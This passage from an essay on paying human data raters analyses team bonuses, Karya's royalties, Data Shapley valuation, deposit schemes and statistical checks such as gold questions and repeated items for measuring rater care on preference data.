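The best-known large shared bonus that seems to have worked was at Continental Airlines. According to INSEAD's *Continental Airlines* (2009), the company was close to its third bankruptcy in 1994 when its chief executive, Gordon Bethune, drew up a turnaround plan that included a punctuality goal and a team bonus. From February 1995, the airline promised all 35,000 hourly employees a monthly bonus if the whole company met its target.

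Free-riding theory predicts that this bonus would achieve almost nothing. With a $100 bonus, an employee's extra effort would earn her one dollar on average only if it raised the company's chance of meeting the target by one percentage point. Hardly anyone in a workforce of 35,000 can make that much difference.

Knez and Simester (2001), in *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines*, nevertheless found evidence that the scheme improved performance. In a 2000 version of the paper, they compared how performance changed at airports where staff were eligible for the bonus and at airports where they weren't. This is a sensible way to separate the effect of the bonus from the rest of the turnaround, much of which presumably affected both kinds of airport. But Continental didn't choose the airports at random, so other differences between them could account for some of the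 effect.

Knez and Simester argue that the bonus worked because employees belonged to small, autonomous work groups. Someone preparing a plane for departure can't watch 35,000 colleagues, but she can see whether the few people next to her are helping. A late departure also shows which group was responsible. Small groups let employees see who is slacking, but they don't fully explain why anyone would confront a slacker, since each employee's gain from doing so was also tiny. Perhaps the bonus mattered less as money than as a shared goal, which made it easier to tell a colleague that she was letting the others down.

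### What isolated raters lack

Most rating pools offer none of this. d'Eon and colleagues reviewed 114 papers on crowd work that combines several people's contributions. The most common arrangement, found in 30 papers, gave workers no information about one another. This group includes most systems that simply combine independent answers, as rating projects usually do. Raters in such a system can't tell whether their colleagues read what they rate. A chat channel with several hundred members, like Katya's at Mercor, lets raters talk to each other but doesn't in itself show them each other's work.

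A company could create some of the missing conditions fairly cheaply by putting raters in fixed teams of about five, having them judge some of the same items, and afterwards showing them each other's choices and reasons under stable pseudonyms. Teammates who have just read the same two answers are well placed to notice when a reason would fit any answer. The company could also let teammates vote on how to divide a bonus. In the NASA contest, team members' votes correlated strongly with observable measures of effort and contribution. d'Eon and colleagues warn that workers may favour themselves or collude when they judge one another, so a company would at least want to ignore votes people cast for themselves.

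A rater who sees her teammates' choices before making her own can copy them, so five matching ratings may reflect only one person's judgement. Even if she sees them only afterwards, she may learn to vote with the group next time. Voting with the group does little harm when raters are applying the company's own rules, but on contested political questions it would suppress the range of views the company wants. For those questions, teammates would have to judge whether a rater had engaged with the answers, not whether they agreed with her.

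Time is harder to provide. People behave better towards colleagues they expect to work with again, but a project that stops after two days, as Katya's did, ends before any norm can form. Norms can also form around the wrong standard. If the team earns a fixed fee per task, its members have reason to resent a colleague who reads slowly, and their pressure would encourage guessing instead of care.

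Team pay also doesn't improve poor measurements. Suppose a rater scores 40 points lower on gold questions when she guesses than when she reads carefully. In a team of 25, her guessing lowers the average by 1.6 points, one twenty-fifth as much, but the random variation in the average is only five times smaller than in her own score. Her effort is therefore five times harder to detect from the team's average than from her own score. If the company already has individual scores, it would do better to base pay on them. A team bonus is worth considering when colleagues can see something that the company can't, and when the bonus falls if they ignore it.

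## Giving raters a share of what their data earns

Companies normally pay bonuses, whether to individual raters or teams, from a budget set before they know what the data is worth. Some organisations instead tie raters' income to the data's value, or ask raters to risk their own money.

A royalty gives every contributor a share of what the whole dataset earns. Marginal-value payment compensates a rater for what her own labels add to the model. Under a deposit scheme, she puts down her own money and loses it if her answer counts as wrong. Only the royalty is a residual claim on the pool, though people describe all three as giving raters a stake. A rater with a royalty earns more when her colleagues do good work, even if she guesses her own labels.

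### Karya's royalties

The best-documented royalties for data workers come from Karya, an Indian nonprofit launched in 2021 that pays mostly rural people to produce AI training data. In 2023, TIME visited villagers in Karnataka who were reading sentences aloud in their native Kannada for a project on tuberculosis. One of them, Chandrika, earned $31.30 for about six hours' work, roughly what she made in a month as a teacher after bus fares. She was also due a 50% bonus once Karya confirmed her recordings were accurate.

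Karya pays royalties on top of the wage and the bonus. Whenever it resells a dataset, it divides all the revenue among the contributors according to the hours they worked. Its chief executive, Manu Chopra, gives an example in *A conversation with Manu Chopra of Karya* (Samarthya-Howard, 2025). If Google pays $100 for a dataset, about $75 goes to the workers and $25 covers Karya's costs. If Microsoft then buys the same dataset for $100, the workers get all of it. Karya wrote a licence to set out this right to further payment, according to Storyboard18's *Workers in rural India are receiving 20 times their minimum wage*.

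The workers are entitled to a share of data sales, but not of what the model earns. If Google's speech software later makes a lot of money, the people who read the sentences get nothing more unless someone buys the recordings again.

By the time of TIME's visit, Karya had paid $116,000 in royalties to around 4,000 workers. That averages $29 each, a little less than Chandrika's basic pay for six hours. None of the workers the reporter met had received royalties, which Chopra said was because they had started so recently. The royalties would have come to less than $4 each if spread over all 30,000 people who had worked for Karya.

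It's unclear how much Karya has paid in royalties since. Karya says it had paid $4.42 million in wages to more than 200,000 workers by July 2026, but it publishes no matching total for royalties. Some of its largest projects can't earn royalties at all. For example, about 48,000 people contributed to Vaani, a collection of Indian dialects that is now open-source, so anyone can download it without paying.

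### What Karya's data shows about quality

Karya's data seems to be good. Kalika Bali, a Microsoft linguist who works with the organisation, told TIME that she typically finds errors in less than 1% of it, and she credited Karya's relatively high wages. Bali is an unpaid member of Karya's oversight board, so this isn't an independent audit.

Several other things could explain the low error rate. Reading aloud in one's first language is easy, and Karya pays a large bonus for accuracy. Some workers may also want the software to succeed. One unemployed father of three said he would be proud if a computer could speak his language. Early evidence also suggests that royalties weren't essential. *Unsung Challenges of Building and Deploying Language Technologies* (2019) reported promising quality from rural trials when Karya was still a research project, years before it had enough data to interest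 a second buyer.

Royalties also probably do little to encourage accuracy. Suppose all 4,000 royalty earners had contributed equally to one dataset that resold for $116,000. If careless reading made one worker's recordings worthless, the buyer would pay $29 less, but her royalty would fall by only 0.7 cents because all 4,000 workers would share the loss. Chandrika's accuracy bonus was $15.65, over 2,000 times as much. The royalties probably came from several smaller datasets, but even in a pool of 40 people, a careless worker would lose only 73 cents.

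Nobody appears to have measured whether royalties, or any other form of ownership, make labels more accurate. Karya would be a good place to test this, because researchers have already run randomised trials there on other subjects, such as whether flexible work from home helps women take up jobs. A fair test would give everyone on a project the same wage and accuracy bonus. Half the workers, chosen at random, would also get a royalty, and the rest would get its expected value in cash. Without the cash payment, the royalty group would be better paid, and any improvement in accuracy might come from the higher pay.

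### Paying for what one rater adds

Dilution disappears if each rater's pay depends on her own contribution. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed a way to calculate this, called Data Shapley. It applies the Shapley value, which d'Eon and colleagues used to split a transcription bonus, to the data behind a model. The company trains a separate model on every possible combination of contributors and scores each model on test questions with known answers. A contributor's value is

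φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of contributors, and v(S) is the score of a model trained on the data from group S. The sum covers every group S that leaves out contributor i. The fraction weights each term so that the sum equals the average improvement contributor i brings when contributors join in a random order.

Suppose Dana, Eve and Fay label comments as abusive or harmless. Dana and Eve label carefully, while Fay guesses. An untrained model classifies 50% of the test comments correctly. Training it on either Dana's or Eve's labels raises its accuracy to 70%. Training it on both raises accuracy only to 76%, because the two sets of labels contain much of the same information. Training it on Fay's labels alone leaves accuracy at 50%. Adding her labels to one careful rater's lowers accuracy from 70% to 66%, and adding them to both careful raters'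 labels lowers it from 76% to 74%.

The table shows how many percentage points each rater adds when she joins.

| Order of joining | Dana | Eve | Fay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dana, Eve, Fay | 20 | 6 | −2 |
| Dana, Fay, Eve | 20 | 8 | −4 |
| Eve, Dana, Fay | 6 | 20 | −2 |
| Eve, Fay, Dana | 8 | 20 | −4 |
| Fay, Dana, Eve | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Fay, Eve, Dana | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| Average | 13 | 13 | −2 |

If each point is worth $100, Dana and Eve get $1,300 each and Fay owes $200. An equal split would have given each of them $800. A simpler method would pay each rater according to how much the model's score drops without her labels, but that undervalues raters whose work overlaps. Removing Dana's labels lowers the score by only 8 points because Eve's labels provide much of the same information, and the same is true of removing Eve's.

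Fay now has a strong reason to read the comments, arguably too strong. Suppose the model would reach 78% if all three raters took care. Each would then get a third of the 28 points, or $933, and Fay would earn $1,133 more than if she guessed. The improvement in the model would be worth only $400, so the other $733 would come out of Dana's and Eve's pay. They are therefore better off if she guesses, whereas under a royalty they would lose money if she did. A company that paid this way couldn't expect them to help her or to report her for guessing.

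Ghorbani and Zou found that a low value is often a sign of bad labels. When they checked three datasets from the least valuable item upwards, they found the mislabelled items early. But good data can have a low value too. When they valued patient records from 22 British health centres for predicting colon cancer, the Nottingham centre's value was clearly negative. They suggested that this was because older patients were more likely to have the disease in the data as a whole but not in Nottingham. If they are right, the Nottingham records were accurate but unusual. A rater who correctly reported the opinions of an unusual community could lose money in the same way.

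### A market in improvements

Abernethy and Frongillo (2011), in *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems*, designed a market that avoids trying every combination. The company posts its current model. A participant proposes a change and deposits enough money to cover the most she could lose. The company adopts the change and posts the new model, which the next participant can change. When the market closes, the company reveals the test data and pays each participant according to how much her change improved the model. If the change made the model worse, the company keeps some or all of her deposit.

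In effect, this pays raters according to one row of the table. If Dana, Eve and Fay, in that order, each turn their labels into a change to the model, Dana makes $2,000, Eve makes $600 and Fay loses $200. The payments add up to $2,400, which is what the improvement is worth, and the company can scale them down to keep part of the gain. But Eve earns less than a third of what Dana does for equally good labels, just because she came second, so raters who expected this would hurry to be first.

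Abernethy and Frongillo were offering an alternative to contests such as the Netflix Prize, which paid $1 million to the first team to improve the company's film predictions by 10% and nothing for 9.9%. Their participants know how to build models, but a rater who can spot an invented reference usually can't propose new settings for a language model. Someone else would need to turn her labels into a change to the model.

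They also recognised that people might not want to bet their own money, and suggested giving the first participants vouchers. Vouchers make it easier to join, but someone who bets with one has less to lose by guessing.

### From three raters to ten thousand

Data Shapley takes 2ⁿ − 1 training runs for n raters. That is seven runs for three raters and over a trillion for 40, the size of OpenAI's early group of contractors. For 10,000 raters, the number of runs has 3,011 digits.

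Ghorbani and Zou reduced the computation by sampling random orders of the data and stopping once adding more made little difference. This still requires training a model many times, which is practical for a small medical classifier but not for a large chatbot.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to estimate the values while training the model only once. At each training step, the method compares the change an example makes to the model with the change that would reduce the model's errors on separate validation examples. The example gains value if the two changes point in the same direction and loses value if they point in opposite directions. In tests on GPT-2, the fastest version added almost nothing to training time. About 16% of a text collection had negative value even though its creators had already filtered it, and removing that 16%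 made training faster.

Computation is therefore less of an obstacle than it was in 2019, but the values are hard to use as wages. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that the company needs the validation examples before training starts. For preference judgements, the company would have to know in advance what good judgement looks like. An example's value also depends on when the model trains on it. Two raters could submit the same label and earn different amounts because the software happened to use one rater's label earlier.

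In *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) reduced the training runs needed for a nine-part collection of preference data from 511 to nine. They trained one model on each part and combined the results mathematically to estimate how a model trained on any mixture would behave. The estimates differed from models trained on those mixtures by at most twice the difference between two training runs on identical data.

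That is accurate enough to compare nine large sources, but probably not 10,000 people. A rater who supplies 0.01% of the data is likely to change the model less than random variation between runs does, so most of her bonus would be due to luck.

Tamine and colleagues scored the models' answers with three different reward models. The valuations broadly agreed, but some sources were worth noticeably more under one reward model than another. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, argue that this is a general problem with the Shapley value and similar methods. Small, reasonable changes to how a company measures a model's performance can shift value from some contributors to others, and this is easy to exploit. Raters would have good reason to distrust a wage formula that their employer could adjust after seeing the data.

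### Deposits in an online court

Kleros, an online arbitration service, uses deposits to settle disputes such as whether a freelancer built the website that a client ordered. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), would-be jurors stake the service's own digital token, PNK, and those who stake more are more likely to get a case. Those chosen look at the evidence and vote, usually between two options. The majority decides the case, and jurors in the minority lose part of their stake to those in the majority.

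Kleros bases its case for this design on an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. People who can't talk to each other but want to give the same answer will look for one that stands out, and the true answer usually does. Each juror votes for the truth because she expects the others to.

A juror who votes with the majority earns the same from a just verdict as from an unjust one, so her deposit is not a residual claim. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach model jurors this way in *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors*, assuming that jurors don't care who wins and that nobody can check the verdict afterwards. Jurors do own tokens, which may lose value if Kleros becomes known for bad decisions, but like small shareholders, they each have only a weak incentive to prevent that.

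Kleros tested the system on image labelling in a trial called Doges on Trial, where jurors decided whether pictures showed "doge", a Shiba Inu dog from an internet joke. About 70% of the votes were for "not doge", and Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3* considers whether a bot could have made money by always voting that way.

An invented example shows how this depends on the deposit. Suppose "not doge" wins 70% of cases, and a juror gains $1 if she agrees with the majority and loses $1 if she doesn't. The bot makes 40 cents a case by always voting "not doge". A careful juror who agrees with the majority 95% of the time makes 90 cents, or 50 cents after subtracting 40 cents' worth of effort. If the loss is $3 instead, the bot loses 20 cents a case, while the careful juror still makes 40 cents after effort.

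But the larger deposit also costs careful jurors money in difficult cases. If honest people disagree about a dispute and a careful juror matches the majority only 70% of the time, she loses 20 cents a case too, plus her effort. Any pay based on agreement has this weakness, but with a deposit she loses her own money rather than missing out on a bonus.

In the real system, the reward varies because the winning jurors share the fees and the lost deposits. If everyone votes the same way, no deposits are lost, so following the crowd in obvious cases is less profitable. Kleros' *Uncommon answers* also discusses setting a different deposit for each answer, so that a juror could lose more by wrongly voting for the usual answer than by wrongly voting for the rare one.

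A deposit could be useful for short projects. In the earlier example, the prospect of future work worth $350 kept a rater honest with few checks. On a two-day project she has no such prospect, but a deposit of $350 would have the same effect. But many raters don't have $350. Chandrika had $2.25 in her bank account when she started working for Karya.

### The case for ownership

People who want data workers to own their data argue mainly that it would be fair, and mostly don't claim that it would make the workers more careful. Policy Circle's *AI training data raises a worker ownership question* discusses Indian workers who get ₹250 to ₹450 an hour, on top of their wages, for recordings of themselves doing physical tasks. The fee pays for their time, but a buyer who owns the video can license it to others and use it in later projects, and the worker gets nothing from that. Chopra makes a similar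 argument for royalties, saying "It's their labor."

This view is often called data as labour. It treats data as the product of people's work, which they should be able to bargain over, rather than as a raw material for companies to collect.

Data can be resold, but that doesn't settle who should get the money. A builder doesn't normally get a share of the rent from a house she built, and few people think that's unfair if she earned a decent wage. The case for giving raters a share is stronger when their wages were low because they had no alternative. In a 2022 post in favour of data cooperatives, Karya contrasted median pay of about $2 an hour with an industry expected to be worth over $8 billion by 2030. Higher wages would also solve this problem, and workers would get the money sooner.

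Data cooperatives could help workers win those higher wages. Their members jointly control who may use the data they produce and on what terms, and share the benefits. *Can data collectives help strengthen vulnerable cultures in the face of AI?* describes growing interest in cooperatives among communities that want an alternative to large technology companies. One rater who withholds 0.01% of a dataset has no bargaining power, but 10,000 raters who withhold all of it might have a lot, depending on how easily the buyer can replace them. Recorded Kannada is scarce, so Kannada speakers are in a better bargaining position than people who compare chatbot answers in English.

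Karya's workers seem to have a right to income from the datasets but little control over them, since Karya itself prices and sells them. A cooperative would give the workers votes, but members of a large cooperative would have as little reason to supervise its managers as small shareholders do.

Ownership could also give data workers more recognition, because a company that pays royalties has to at least keep a list of who they are. Joan Kinyua, the founding president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, argued in an interview with the AI Now Institute that talk of "human capital" makes the people behind AI invisible.

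The effect on retention is less clear. A worker who has earned a royalty receives it whether or not she stays, so it gives her no direct reason to stay. In 2023, Karya wanted people to move on after earning $1,500 so that others could have a turn. A company that wanted to keep experienced raters could pay royalties only to those still working for it, but people like Katya, whose projects end suddenly, would then lose their royalties.

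### Who can afford to wait

Royalties arrive late, if at all, and many data workers need money now. Several of the villagers TIME met had medical debts, and local lenders charged high interest. If a worker pays 5% a month on a loan, a $29 royalty that arrives in two years is worth about $9 to her today.

The royalty can also lower workers' upfront wages. Chopra told Samarthya-Howard that Karya prices a dataset low because it expects to sell it several times. If nobody else buys it, the workers have sold their data cheaply. He said a buyer who wants exclusive use might pay ten times as much. If three quarters of a $1,000 exclusive sale went to the workers, they would get $750 straight away. Without exclusivity, at $75 for the first sale and $100 for each later one, they would need seven resales to earn more.

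Karya limits the risk to workers by paying them at least $5 an hour, regardless of what the data later earns. If a company instead replaced part of the wage with royalties, some of the poorest people in the AI industry would have part of their income depend on its sales.

Putting some risk on workers can make sense if they work harder as a result. In Herbst's experiment with data-entry workers, fixed wages protected people from bad days but reduced productivity by an estimated 6.4% compared with the average. A piece rate gives up some of that protection in return for more effort. A royalty in a large pool makes a worker's income just as uncertain but produces almost no extra effort.

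## Contracts for preference raters when there is no answer key

A company has to measure a preference rater's care without an answer key if it wants to reward her for that care instead of giving her a share of what the whole pool's data earns. Liu and colleagues calculated how many judgements the company needs to check to tell a careful rater from one who sometimes guesses. They compared checking against an expert's choices with checking against the rater's own earlier choices.

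### Comparing a rater with an expert

On a pair where a share p of careful people prefer the first answer, a rater with commitment level η chooses it with probability

ηp + (1 − η)/2 = ½ + η(p − ½)

Suppose an expert judges the same pair and chooses the first answer with probability pₑ. The two agree if both choose the first answer or both choose the second. Adding the probabilities of these two cases gives

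P(agree) = ½ + 2η(p − ½)(pₑ − ½)

If we write c for 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½), this becomes (1 + cη)/2. Some pairs are easier than others, so the company needs the average of c over all the pairs, which Liu and colleagues call c̄:

P(agree with the expert) = (1 + c̄η)/2

The number c̄ measures how well the expert's choices predict a careful rater's. It is 1 if everybody agrees about every pair, and 0 if careful people split evenly on every pair, in which case a careful rater matches the expert only half the time.

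Suppose 75% of careful people prefer the same answer in each pair, and the expert also chooses it 75% of the time. Then c̄ = 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.25. A rater who is always careful agrees with the expert on 62.5% of pairs. A rater with η = 0.8, who guesses on one pair in five, agrees on 60%.

To tell these two raters apart, the company has to set a pass mark between 60% and 62.5% and check enough items that luck rarely carries either rater across it. If the agreement rates are a₀ and a₁, and the company accepts a 5% chance of error each way, the number of items is about

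n = [1.645 × (√(a₀(1 − a₀)) + √(a₁(1 − a₁))) / (a₁ − a₀)]²

The 1.645 is the number of standard errors that leaves 5% in one tail of a normal distribution. With 60% and 62.5%, n is about 4,100. At $1 per re-check, as in the earlier example, the company would spend about $4,100 to assess a rater who earns 50 cents an item.

A better expert, who always named the answer that most careful people prefer, would raise c̄ to 0.5 and lower the number of items the company needs to about 860. But such an expert is hard to find, and a company that had one would have little need for the other raters.

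### Asking the same rater twice

The alternative is to show a rater some items a second time, without telling her, and see whether she makes the same choice. Survey designers often do this. Liu and colleagues assume that a careful rater contradicts herself with probability δ/2, because she sometimes changes her mind about close cases. A rater who guesses contradicts herself half the time. The chance that she repeats her choice is therefore

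η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = (1 + (1 − δ)η)/2

This has the same form as the expert formula, with 1 − δ in place of c̄. If δ is 0.1, the always-careful rater repeats her choice on 95% of the items and the rater with η = 0.8 does so on 86%. The gap is nine percentage points instead of two and a half, and about 110 repeated items are enough to tell the two raters apart. At 50 cents each, these items cost $55.

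The formula treats care as a single decision that covers both appearances of the item. If the rater decides separately each time, her consistency shows only when she reads carefully both times, and the agreement rate of the rater with η = 0.8 drops to about 79%. She is then easier to catch, and about 40 repeats would be enough. But a company that used the original formula would underestimate how careful she was.

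The much larger saving from repeating items, compared with expert checks, depends on why raters disagree. If an answer gets 75% of the votes because three in four raters firmly prefer it, a careful rater who sees the item twice will nearly always repeat her choice. If instead every rater wavers and picks that answer three times out of four, a careful rater will agree with herself only 62.5% of the time. She would agree with an expert equally often, so repeating the item would be no more informative than an expert check. Repeating items works best when tastes differ between people but stay stable within each person.

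In that case, the check also lets a company that wants a range of views test a rater's effort without penalising her opinions. A rater with an unusual view on a contested political question disagrees with most experts, but her own answers are consistent.

The main objection is that a rater can be consistent without being careful. A rater who always picks the longer answer takes about a second per item and repeats her choice every time, so she scores 100% while the careful rater scores 95%. The company can catch someone who always clicks on the left-hand answer by swapping the two sides when it repeats the item, but this doesn't catch her, because the longer answer is still longer after the swap. The model leaves out raters like her because every careless rater in it chooses at random.

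### Four datasets, and the problem of who checks the expert

Liu and colleagues used four public collections of preference data to see how large these effects might be in practice. PKU-SafeRLHF has 83,000 entries on how harmless and helpful answers are, and HelpSteer has 37,000 samples that people scored on five qualities. UltraFeedback consists of answers scored by GPT-4, and Skywork has 77,000 pairs selected from other public data. For each pair in every collection, they estimated how strongly people would prefer one answer to the other.

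They then calculated a lower limit on the errors of any expert-based test, including one that knows the true split of opinion on every pair. Three of the collections need between 100 and 500 checked items to bring that limit down to a reasonable level, because opinion on most pairs is nearly evenly divided. Skywork needs far fewer, since one answer is usually clearly better. These figures are lower than 4,100 partly because they are for a perfect test, whereas a real expert contributes only her own opinion.

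Even the optimistic figures are a problem for a company that wants to assess its raters regularly. Liu and colleagues give the example of a rater who produces 1,000 judgements a week. An expert would have to re-judge a few hundred of them every week for every rater, and a company that can pay for that much expert time could have the experts do the rating instead.

The company would then have to find out whether the experts were careful. If the expert also guesses on some items and has a commitment level of ηₑ, the chance of agreement becomes (1 + c̄ηηₑ)/2, which stays the same if the two commitment levels are swapped. If either the rater or the expert guesses on a fifth of the items and the other is careful, they agree 60% of the time, and the score can't show which one is guessing.

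In simulations, repeated items did better than the lower limit for expert checks over a wide range of sample sizes. The advantage was greatest for PKU-SafeRLHF, where opinion is most evenly divided. But no real rater judged anything twice for the study, and the values of δ are assumptions. The estimates of how opinion divides come from reward models for two of the datasets and from GPT-4 for a third. A company could measure δ fairly cheaply by paying a few people it trusts to rate the same items twice, a week apart, and it would be wise to do so before relying on the figure of 110.

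### Choosing gold questions

Gold questions, which have known answers, can work even for matters of taste, because some pairs are so one-sided that nearly everyone who reads them agrees. If 98% of careful raters choose the expected answer, the rater with η = 0.8 chooses it 88% of the time, and it takes about 60 such questions to tell her apart from a careful rater.

| Check | Agreement, η = 0.8 | Agreement, η = 1 | Items needed |
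|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expert who shares the public's 75–25 split | 60% | 62.5% | 4,100 |
| Expert who always names the majority's choice | 70% | 75% | 860 |
| Repeated item, δ = 0.1 | 86% | 95% | 110 |
| Gold question that 98% of careful raters get right | 88% | 98% | 60 |

In a follow-up paper, Liu and colleagues recommend choosing gold questions that have very certain answers and look like the rest of the work. If careful people split evenly on a pair, a rater's choice doesn't show how much effort she made. If a gold question stands out, she can read that one and guess on the others. They suggest using a few tens of gold questions, up to about a hundred, because raters can defeat a smaller set more easily.

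To find pairs where the preferred answer is certain, the researchers used an existing reward model to estimate the probability that people prefer each answer, and kept the pairs with the most extreme estimates. Among the 10% of pairs with the most extreme estimates, the model's prediction matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time in most of the six preference datasets they tested. Two other reward models gave similar results. The researchers suggest that human experts then review the selected pairs and remove doubtful ones.

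They also tested gold questions on 90 people from Prolific, who each chose the safer of two answers to nine prompts. Two of the nine were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 participants, the gold questions were ordinary-looking pairs that the reward model had picked. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction that named the response to select, as attention checks in surveys often do.

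| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven, both gold questions right | Accuracy on the other seven, at least one wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary-looking pair | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Pair with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

People who passed the ordinary-looking questions did 11 percentage points better on the rest of the work than people who failed them. When the check was an instruction, the difference was only seven points. Obvious checks letting some careless people through would explain the smaller difference, but the evidence is weak because each person answered only seven other questions, and chance could easily account for a four-point change.

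The experiment also can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn it. The seven other questions had fairly clear answers too, which is how the researchers could mark them, so the results don't show how well gold questions predict care on close calls.

Gold questions are probably weakest on close calls, because the two criteria conflict. Most ordinary pairs in these datasets divide opinion, so a set of extremely one-sided pairs is not typical of the work. A rater can skim everything, answer the obvious cases correctly and guess on the rest. She would pass nearly every gold question while adding noise to the pairs that most need careful reading. The model rules this out by assuming that she takes the same care over every item. If the reward model used to select the gold questions has learnt to favour long answers, the longer answer will also often be the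 "correct" one, and a rater who always picks it will pass. Any hidden check, whether a gold question or a repeated item, stops working once raters can recognise it.

### Turning a score into pay

Once the company has chosen a check, the simplest pay formula is linear, with a fixed amount plus a sum proportional to the share of checked items that match. In the running example, 100 careful comparisons take $40 worth of effort. Careful reading raises a rater's expected agreement from ½ to (1 + c)/2, where c stands for c̄ or 1 − δ, depending on the check. To make that increase of c/2 worth $40 to the rater, the company has to pay at least $80/c for a perfect score, on top of the fixed amount.

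With repeated items and δ = 0.1, that is $89, or 89 cents per percentage point. With expert checks and c̄ = 0.25, it is $320, or $3.20 per point. If the company checks ten items, luck typically moves a careful rater's pay by about $6 with repeated items and about $49 with expert checks. To keep her average pay at $50 with expert checks, the company would have to subtract $150 from everyone's pay. A careful rater who matched the expert on only four of the ten items would owe the company $22.

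Most people dislike gambling with their wages and want higher average pay in return. Liu and colleagues measure the cost of this by comparing each contract with an ideal one, in which the company can see η directly and pays a fixed sum for the level it wants, η*. The shortfall from the ideal is what the company loses because its check is imperfect. Under linear pay with n checked items, the shortfall is proportional to

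1/(I × n), where I = c²/(1 − c²η*²)

The quantity I is the Fisher information, which measures how much one observation reveals about an unknown number. If the company wants η* = 0.9, it is about 0.07 for the expert check and 2.4 for the repeated item, so one repeat gives about as much information as 36 expert checks.

Companies often prefer a bonus that the rater either gets or doesn't. For such a contract, the shortfall is proportional to

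1/√(I × n × ln n)

which falls much more slowly. Going from 100 checked items to 10,000 cuts the shortfall by a factor of 100 under linear pay but only by about 14 with a bonus. Liu and colleagues also proved that no contract, however complicated, can improve on the 1/(I × n) rate.

The bonus does worse because the rater adapts to it. Extra care helps her only if she might otherwise miss the pass mark. When the company checks many items, a rater well above the mark is almost certain to pass, so she can ease off with little risk. She does so until she is only about √(ln n/n) above the mark, where she still occasionally fails through bad luck. If the company raises the mark, she will settle just above the new one. In earlier work by Frick, Iijima and Ishii, where workers could choose only between a few fixed levels of effort, a bonus approached the ideal extremely fast. The slower rate seems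 more realistic because raters can take slightly less care whenever they like. It also fits the typo experiment, in which workers who knew they needed to find only five typos found fewer than workers with a vaguer target.

These formulas describe how fast the shortfall shrinks but don't give its size. In one of Liu and colleagues' numerical examples, with repeated items and δ = 0.02, linear pay fell short by about 0.0123/n, while the ideal contract was worth about 0.30 to the company in the same units. With 100 repeats, the company would lose only 0.04% of that value by using linear pay, so a better contract could add little. If raters didn't mind risk, linear pay would match the ideal contract with a single checked item, provided the company could also collect money from raters who scored badly.

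A bonus has advantages too. In the follow-up paper, Liu and colleagues note that linear pay gives the company less control over how much care a rater takes, while a pass mark sets a clear standard. A bonus is also easier to explain, and a rater who fails still gets her base pay. Neither form of pay corrects for a bad check. A rater who always picks the longer answer would earn any bonus based on consistency, and under linear pay she would earn about $4 more than the careful rater while avoiding $40 worth of effort.

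### Letting workers check each other

Companies often have several raters judge the same pair anyway, so they could pay each rater for agreeing with the others. Bohren and Kravitz (2013) analysed this kind of payment in *Incentives for Spot Market Labor When Output is Unverifiable*, for a firm that hires strangers online for a single job. The firm can't tell whether an answer is right, and it can withhold pay but can't fine anybody.

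In their example, workers look for obscene images on an auction website, where 5% of images are obscene. Looking at an image takes two cents' worth of effort and always reveals whether it is obscene. If the firm could see who had looked, it would pay two cents an image. Since it can't, it gives each image to two workers and pays them only if they agree. A worker who marks an image as acceptable without looking still agrees with a colleague who looked 95% of the time, so looking raises her chance of being paid by only five percentage points. The wage has to be 40 cents to make that increase worth two cents of effort. With two workers, each image costs the firm 80 cents.

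Bohren and Kravitz reduce the cost by bundling. The firm gives each worker ten images and pays her only if she agrees with her colleagues on every image that someone else also checked. If the firm duplicates all ten, a worker who doesn't look at any of them has a 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, chance of being paid. She now risks 40% of her pay instead of 5%, so a wage of five cents an image is enough to make her look. Paying two workers for every image costs ten cents an image, and duplicating only about four images in five costs slightly less. With larger bundles, the cost approaches the original two cents.

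Alchian and Demsetz's firm has a specialist monitor, but in this scheme each worker's output is used to check someone else's. The firm therefore doesn't need an expert monitor or a way to check her. It could save even more by paying only the workers whose images it had duplicated, but Bohren and Kravitz exclude such contracts because the firm could then avoid paying people by not checking them.

Bundling relies on careful workers always agreeing, which they almost do about obscene images but not about chatbot answers. If 75% of careful raters prefer the same answer in each pair, two of them chosen at random will agree on 62.5% of pairs. They would agree on ten pairs in a row less than 1% of the time, so almost every careful rater would go unpaid. A company could require fewer matches, but the contract would then be an ordinary bonus with a pass mark.

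Workers can also collect the full wage under this scheme without looking at the images, if they all mark every image as acceptable and so always agree. Something similar happened in the ESP Game, an online game that awarded points when two players gave a picture the same label. Players could do well by typing very common words, so the designers made those words worth no points.

### Taking away the agreement that comes for free

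Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a way to remove the reward for blind agreement. Their scheme rewards two raters for agreeing on an item they share and subtracts the agreement expected from their general habits, which it estimates from items they don't share.

Suppose Gita and Hana each label two comments as abusive or harmless. They share one comment, and each has another to herself. Gita gains a point if their labels for the shared comment match, and loses a point if their labels for their separate comments match.

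| Shared comment | Separate comments | Gita's score |
|---|---|---:|
| Same label | Different labels | 1 |
| Same label | Same label | 0 |
| Different labels | Different labels | 0 |
| Different labels | Same label | −1 |

If both always answer "harmless", they match on the shared comment and on the separate ones, so Gita scores zero. If either labels at random, a match is equally likely on the shared comment and the separate ones, so her score averages zero. Only labels that depend on what the comments say can match more often on the shared comment than on the separate ones.

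Now suppose both read carefully and label 90% of comments correctly, and 80% of all comments are harmless. They agree on the shared comment 82% of the time. Each uses the label "harmless" for 74% of comments, so their labels for two unrelated comments match 62% of the time. Gita's average score is the difference, about 0.20 points. In general, if careful raters are right with probability p and a share h of comments is harmless, the average is

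2(2p − 1)² × h(1 − h)

If reading a comment takes a rater 40 cents' worth of effort, the company has to pay at least $1.95 a point to make reading worthwhile. In the full scheme, every item is used both as the shared item and as a separate one, so a rater can't gain by giving odd answers to her separate items.

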